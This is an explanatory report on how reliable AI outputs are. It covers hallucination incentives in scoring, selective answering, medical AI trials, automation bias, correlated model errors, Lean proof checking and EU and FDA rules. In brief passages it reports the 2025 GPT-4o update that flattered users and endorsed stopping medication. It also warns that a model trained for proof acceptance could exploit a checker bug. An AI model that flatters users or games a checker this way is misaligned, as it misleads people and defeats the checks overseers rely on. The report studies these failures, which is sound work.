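All this concerns pre-training. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage that answer. If a four-option question gives one point for the right answer and nothing for anything else, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K for the same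 reason, but notes that the argument is weaker for open questions, where a blind guess earns almost nothing.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering gains points on average only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering gains 0.2 points on average if the model is 80% likely to be right and loses 0.2 if it is 70% likely. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

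The proof covers only models straight from pre-training, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that a system with a database and a calculator would never fabricate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also states that fabrication is not inevitable, even though no model can answer every question.

Invented references are harder to explain. Publications usually appear many times in the training data, so the argument about facts seen once predicts few errors, yet models have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how poorly networks store such details. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2024 framework behind this work does not account for truth, so it counts a new and true statement as a hallucination if the statement could not have come from the source documents. This objection applies less to the 2025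 proof, which also works when the errors are actually false.

The argument about tests has the weakest evidence. It shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not how much of today's fabrication results from developers pursuing those scores.

Fabrication rates vary widely among current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of specialist knowledge, defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. Two Gemini 4 models had rates of about 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, but its fabrication rate was about 57%, because its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, out of the 21% that were not fully right. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model could achieve it by declining to answer almost every question.

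When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 probably understates the improvement.

### Answering only when confident

In selective answering, a system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to someone else. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. Evaluating such a system requires measuring both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that a single score misleads because plain accuracy counts declining as an error, while a simple hallucination rate counts it as a success.

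Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the trade-off on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right / wrong / declined, no check | Right / wrong / declined, with check |
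| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, coverage fell from 99% to 70%, and risk fell from about 28% to 13%. The checked version used extra computation and gave 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but it also gave 19 fewer wrong ones. It would still rank lower on accuracy.

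Even when told that a wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that training with a moderate reward for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

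The error rate among a model's most confident answers also depends on how confidence is measured. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered the 80% of questions in a science test on which it was most confident. It got 36.9% of them wrong when confidence came from average token probabilities, and 27.1% when it came from asking the model to check its own answer. On a test built around common misconceptions, the error rate fell less, from 44.4% to 39.5%.

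A badly calibrated signal can still be useful, because selective answering only requires ranking the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for the conjectures were far too high, but it solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with those 17.

However, the threshold has to be set using measured results on similar inputs. If the cow-and-camel network answered only when it was at least 95% confident, it would answer for half the animals at the zoo. Its risk would drop from 50% to 10%, because it misreads one shape in ten. But its confidence would imply an error rate of only 0.6%.

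## What happens when people rely on these systems where errors are costly?

Among fields where errors can do serious harm, medicine has the most evidence, and the results are mixed. Swedish radiologists who worked with AI found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms. But several language models that did very well on medical questions scored much lower when researchers altered the questions. Clinicians also often follow wrong advice from AI systems. Most of these studies measured the quality of answers and did not track whether patients' health improved.

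### Breast screening in Sweden

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University, 2026). It was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

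| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. The trial's main aim was to check that AI did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim but did not show that AI reduced the rate of interval cancers.

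Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers stay the same. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* lists about 53,000 women in each group. For groups of that size, the published rates imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with roughly 260 and 93 without it. Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. Finding cancer early can save lives, but some slow-growing cancers would never have caused harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, so it is less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless. Only longer follow-up can show whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

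Because the trial assigned participants to groups at random, it is strong evidence that this arrangement worked in Swedish screening. It does not show how well the AI would do alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A different product, or a later version of Transpara, could behave differently.

### Simulated diagnosis

Microsoft's system MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain that a single language model plays all five doctors on a panel. One doctor, for example, keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another looks for evidence against the top one.

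In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 focused on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis after tests costing $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and the model reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

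Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The journal *Science* published the results in October 2026.

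In the 2025 version of the study, the physicians were 21 generalists, who in practice would refer many such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues also barred them from looking anything up, to keep them from finding the published cases online. In the later results, physicians with references scored higher but were still far behind.

A language model played the roles of patient and laboratory. If someone ordered a test that the original case did not include, the model invented a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems with eight, and none gave away the diagnosis. Another model marked the answers and disagreed with physicians on five of 112 diagnoses. In four of those, the physicians thought it had been too strict. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the high scores, because the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared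 after the models' training data ended.

More seriously, the study could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there, because none of the difficult cases involved a healthy person or someone with a harmless complaint. The simulated patient also answered in clinical language from a complete file, whereas a real patient may forget, misunderstand or leave something out.

AI also outperformed physicians on real emergency cases, but by a smaller margin. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Summarizing what appears to be the same study, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) names the model as o1 and recommends using such models only to supplement a doctor's judgement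 until they have been tested in trials that follow patients forward in time. Microsoft plans a study of that kind in Boston to test how well MAI-DxO can sort patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

### Medical questions with something changed

Language models now do very well on ordinary medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national examination. Two other groups altered medical questions to find out what such scores depend on.

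In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 175 questions about medical images that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image, then removed the images. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | With image | Without image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
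| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored so low without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want. The other models guessed partly because they were instructed to reply only with an option. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, the score expected from random guessing, so the original options must have contained clues. Many of these questions are available online, and a model may have learned which answer goes with a familiar set of options.

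In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Both models still scored well above 20%, so they did use the images, though less reliably than their original scores suggested.

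Reordering the answer options did little harm when the image was present. GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, probably by chance. This weakens the study's broader claim that leading models change their answers after trivial edits.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 text questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

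In the original version, a model can pick the most plausible option without being sure about the rest, while in the new version it has to reject all four. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should not lose accuracy. People might lose points too, though the study did not test them. But the loss varied so much between models that the harder format can't be the whole explanation.

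Newer models will probably do better on both tests. In Bedi and colleagues' study, scores fell least for the two models trained to reason at length, and Gu and colleagues saw modest improvement from one generation of models to the next. But neither study included a model from 2026, and the altered questions are now public, so a high score today could partly reflect memorisation.

### Moving to another hospital

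A network that reads medical scans can fail in a new hospital because of distribution shift. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. On new X-rays from those systems, it gave a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it 93.1% of the time. At a third hospital system, it did so 81.5% of the time.

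The networks could use the source of an X-ray as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the two hospital systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, and a network could tell almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 86.1%. This shortcut was useless at the third hospital. The networks are old and small by current standards, but the same arithmetic applies to any network whose training data mixes hospitals with very different rates of a disease.

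### Medical scores and doses

Doctors use formulas to estimate risks and choose doses. Nikhil Khandekar and colleagues released the benchmark MedCalc-Bench in 2024 to test whether a model can read a patient's notes and carry out one of 55 such calculations. The best model they tested, GPT-4, got about 51% right when given a worked example.

The benchmark accepted many answers within 5% of the correct value, so a model could make a mistake and still be marked correct. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) cleaned up the benchmark and checked separately whether a model had chosen the right formula, found the right values in the notes and calculated correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current model would score.

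The three kinds of mistake need different remedies. A common formula for how well the kidneys clear a drug is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys are working from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.25 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives a creatinine clearance of 28.3 millilitres per minute. A model that omits the formula's factor for women gets 33.3. The recommended dose of the blood thinner enoxaparin is lower when clearance is below 30, so this mistake could lead to too high a dose. Running the calculation as code would not help, because the formula would still be missing the factor.

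### A towed truck and a flattering update

In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles and, in its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. Waymo explained that the pickup was at an odd angle to the tow truck, across two lanes.

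This looks like brittleness, since a rare arrangement of familiar objects led to a wrong answer. But the filing doesn't state whether a neural network was at fault or whether the training data lacked such scenes. It supports only the conclusion that the software twice mispredicted an unusual vehicle.

Updates carry a separate risk. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger people, for example by encouraging impulsive acts. It did not report that anyone was harmed, so this counts as a near miss.

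The update had done well in standard tests before release and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company later blamed a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. That cause differs from catastrophic forgetting as the experiments on language models define it, but the effect on users was similar, because an update meant as an improvement damaged behaviour they relied on.

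### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Hospitals usually keep a doctor in charge of the final decision to catch the machine's mistakes, but doctors can miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

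| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, but the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating when it was wrong. They still did so less than half the time, and the exact rate is uncertain because there were only five radiologists in the most experienced group. The comparison is between right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

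A randomised trial from 2025 found a smaller effect with a language model. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which evidently did not fully protect them.

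These results are compatible with the Swedish trial. Dratsch and colleagues made the advice wrong in 30% of the main set, far more often than a useful product would be. If the advice is usually right, following it too readily can still raise overall accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to catch. The Swedish trial measured that overall effect and found it favourable.

### Are AI errors different from human ones?

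In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that supervision might fail because society's safeguards against human error rely on mistakes following familiar patterns. Surgical teams count their instruments, for example, and casinos rotate their dealers before they tire. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, several at a time, and often know when they don't know enough. Language models, Schneier and Sanders argue, make mistakes at seemingly random points and state them as confidently as correct answers. For example, a model that can explain what makes a product profitable might still make a basic error about what money is.

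A radiologist supervising a trainee expects mistakes on difficult images, but a neural network may fail on an easy one because it comes from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. GPT-5 chose a diagnosis without receiving the image, whereas a doctor who couldn't see an X-ray would say so. When asked for its reasons afterwards, GPT-5 could describe findings from the image it had never received.

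The weaker part of the claim is that the errors are random. Carry errors in long sums, guesses from familiar answer options and the two collisions with one towed truck all occurred under conditions that someone could identify, at least afterwards. The errors look random to a person who does not know those conditions. It is also an overstatement that models are equally confident whether they are right or wrong, since even badly calibrated models are usually somewhat more confident when they are right.

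The distinction affects which safeguards will work. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. This can catch errors that vary between attempts, as it did when Kalai and colleagues asked models each question twice, but not errors that the model makes every time. For example, the second Waymo car was in effect a repeat of the first, and it made the same mistake.

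When humans and AI systems make different errors, each can catch the other's mistakes, so these differences don't always make supervision harder. The Swedish radiologists may have benefited from this. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, however, radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own rating, so their judgement was no longer independent of it.

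## What can justify relying on an AI output?

The strongest justification is a check of the output itself, which doesn't depend on how the system produced it. This is practical when checking an answer takes less work than finding one. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but a single multiplication confirms a proposed answer. When no such check exists, users have to rely on second opinions, tests and limits on how they use the system.

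### Checking a proof

Mathematics has some of the most reliable checks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the construction that two others depended on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

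About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in the proof-checking language Lean, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Alone, this is weak evidence for proof checking, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no code.

The way the checker works is the better evidence. Each small step in a Lean proof must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, as it would after a sign error. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a network wrote the proof.

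The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement matches the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena shows a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

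For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only one of the paper's corollaries. An expert can usually compare the Lean statement with the paper's quickly, but this is harder when the Lean statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. In November, Xena reported that nobody had yet made these comparisons systematically for OpenAI's release, but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

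The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences. According to a developer's account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof was invalid but exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported. Lean (2026) recommends also using a separate checker, nanoda, when a proof might be malicious. Nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

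An accidental error in a proof is very unlikely to get past two checkers because of bugs in both. The risk is greater with a network trained to get proofs accepted, because training rewards any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug.

Even a mechanical check can require a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and a blogger who checked it had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

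### A second opinion

Most outputs, such as diagnoses and forecasts, have no check of this kind. The usual substitute is redundancy, which means having a second person or system review the work. Its value depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

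Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses 5% of errors and the misses are independent, both miss 0.25%. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. The second reviewer then cuts the number of missed errors roughly in half instead of by a factor of 20.

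Measured correlations between language models are often in this range. On everyday calculations, Herambourg and colleagues found correlations from about 0.38 to 0.65 between chat apps' results. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

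effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With k = 9 judges, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement was useful evidence. However, nine independent judges of this quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

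That test counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, though some of them disagreed. This is a weakness because several models could reasonably give the same minority answer to an ambiguous sentence. However, Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall.

Different models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

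In a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

Comparing models in pairs can still understate the risk that all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. No method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on that test.

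Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, this share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second reviewer can therefore be more useful than one that differs more from the first. When the combined models are about equally good, though, Chen found that a diverse group did better.

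Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the material. The test can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

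A person may be a more independent reviewer than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the reviewer should reach a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because automation bias would otherwise make the two opinions less independent.

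### A safeguard for each failure

Distribution shift is a reason to limit the conditions in which a network is used. The pneumonia network did worse at a third hospital system, so a hospital should test a product on its own patients before relying on it. Such limits cover only conditions that someone thought of, and few people would have thought of a pickup truck being towed backwards.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining cases. Because detectors often miss unfamiliar inputs, a hospital should also compare a random sample of outputs with the correct answers. This check is slow when errors are rare. If the error rate rises from 1% to 2%, a monthly sample of 100 cases contains only one extra error on average, and 13% of such samples contain no errors. It is slower still when the correct answer becomes known only months later, as with a missed cancer.

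The most informative test of a defence against deliberate attack is whether it withstands people who know how it works and adapt their attacks to it. Such attackers broke most of the defences for image classifiers examined in 2018, and newly trained opponents beat each improved version of the Go program KataGo.

Even standard robustness tests can be unreliable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine image networks under the same limit on computation. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result from all the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. Small differences in the code, such as the number of restarts, can cause such gaps. Some other attacks crashed under certain conditions.

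A developer who used the weaker version could therefore report high robust accuracy for a network that is easy to fool. AttackBench helps testers choose a better attack, but it compares attacks with the best results found so far, and a future attack could be stronger.

These problems mostly make networks look safer than they are. They do not cast doubt on successful attacks, because anyone can run the network on the altered picture and see the wrong answer. Testers can reduce these problems by using several attacks and checking that each one works on an undefended network.

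Because of catastrophic forgetting, a model must be fully retested after every update, including on abilities the update was not meant to change. Abro and Tahir's fine-tuned models show how often one of those abilities gets worse. The retest should compare the old and new versions question by question, as Harmon and colleagues did, not only by average score.

A retest can't reveal damage to an ability it doesn't cover, as with the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It can also miss damage to an ability it covers with only a few questions. If 20 questions test a skill and the update raises the model's failure rate by 10 percentage points, the model will get about two more wrong, which could be chance. Users of an online model also may not know that it has changed. A contract that fixes the version or requires notice of changes makes retesting possible.

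For calculation, the best safeguard is exact software, plus a check that the model ran it and copied the result correctly. The exception is Sketchpad, which made a network's own steps exact by testing every possible step. Neither approach can detect a wrong formula. Checking the units or roughly estimating the size of the answer catches some wrong formulas, but not a small error such as the missing factor in the kidney formula. Declining to answer when confidence is low can reduce the remaining errors in all these cases, although confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

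### How many tests are enough?

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the carries in a long sum.

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with an error rate above 3/n would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Passing therefore supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/n.

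| Error rate to support | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

In October's arithmetic test, GPT-6.1 Sol got all 120 products right. That suggests an error rate below about 2.5% for similar products, but a rate near that limit would be far too high for a bank that performs thousands of calculations a day. The model may be much more accurate, but 120 problems are too few to show it.

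The same arithmetic applies to claims about redundancy. To support the 0.25% joint miss rate of two independent reviewers, a hospital would need to test them on 1,200 known errors and find none that both missed. A joint miss rate of 2.6% would normally show up much sooner, because both reviewers would miss about three of every 120 errors.

The trials must be independent. A thousand video frames from one drive through a snowstorm may provide little more evidence than a single frame, because a network that misreads a sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next. The tested cases must also resemble those in use. If Network A had read 3,000 clear road signs without an error, the rule would have supported an error rate below 0.1% on clear signs, but the network would still have misread every snowy one.

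The rule does not cover an attacker, who searches for inputs that fail instead of drawing them at random. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts at zero after an update, because the earlier tests examined different weights. Full retesting is therefore a lot of work for a system that must be very reliable and changes often. A developer can reduce that work by keeping the weights fixed or limiting each change to a part that others can test separately.

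### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers several of these safeguards. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, protect it against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article mentions redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve robustness. It does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials.

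These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the delay covers the sections containing the requirements for high-risk systems, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The new dates appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026:

| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
| --- | --- |
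| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay is that the detailed technical standards are late. A system that meets an official standard counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirement, so the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of these standards, on quality management. Until the others are published, developers have to justify their own choice of tests, and AttackBench shows how much that choice can affect the result.

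The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that count as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer seek advance authorisation for such changes through a predetermined change control plan.

In December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan for changing an AI device describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release an update covered by the plan without another application if it follows the agreed procedure. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

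This arrangement suits planned retraining, such as adding scans from a new type of machine. But forgetting can damage abilities that nobody intended to change, such as reading scans from the older machines, so the agreed tests also need to cover the device's existing functions.
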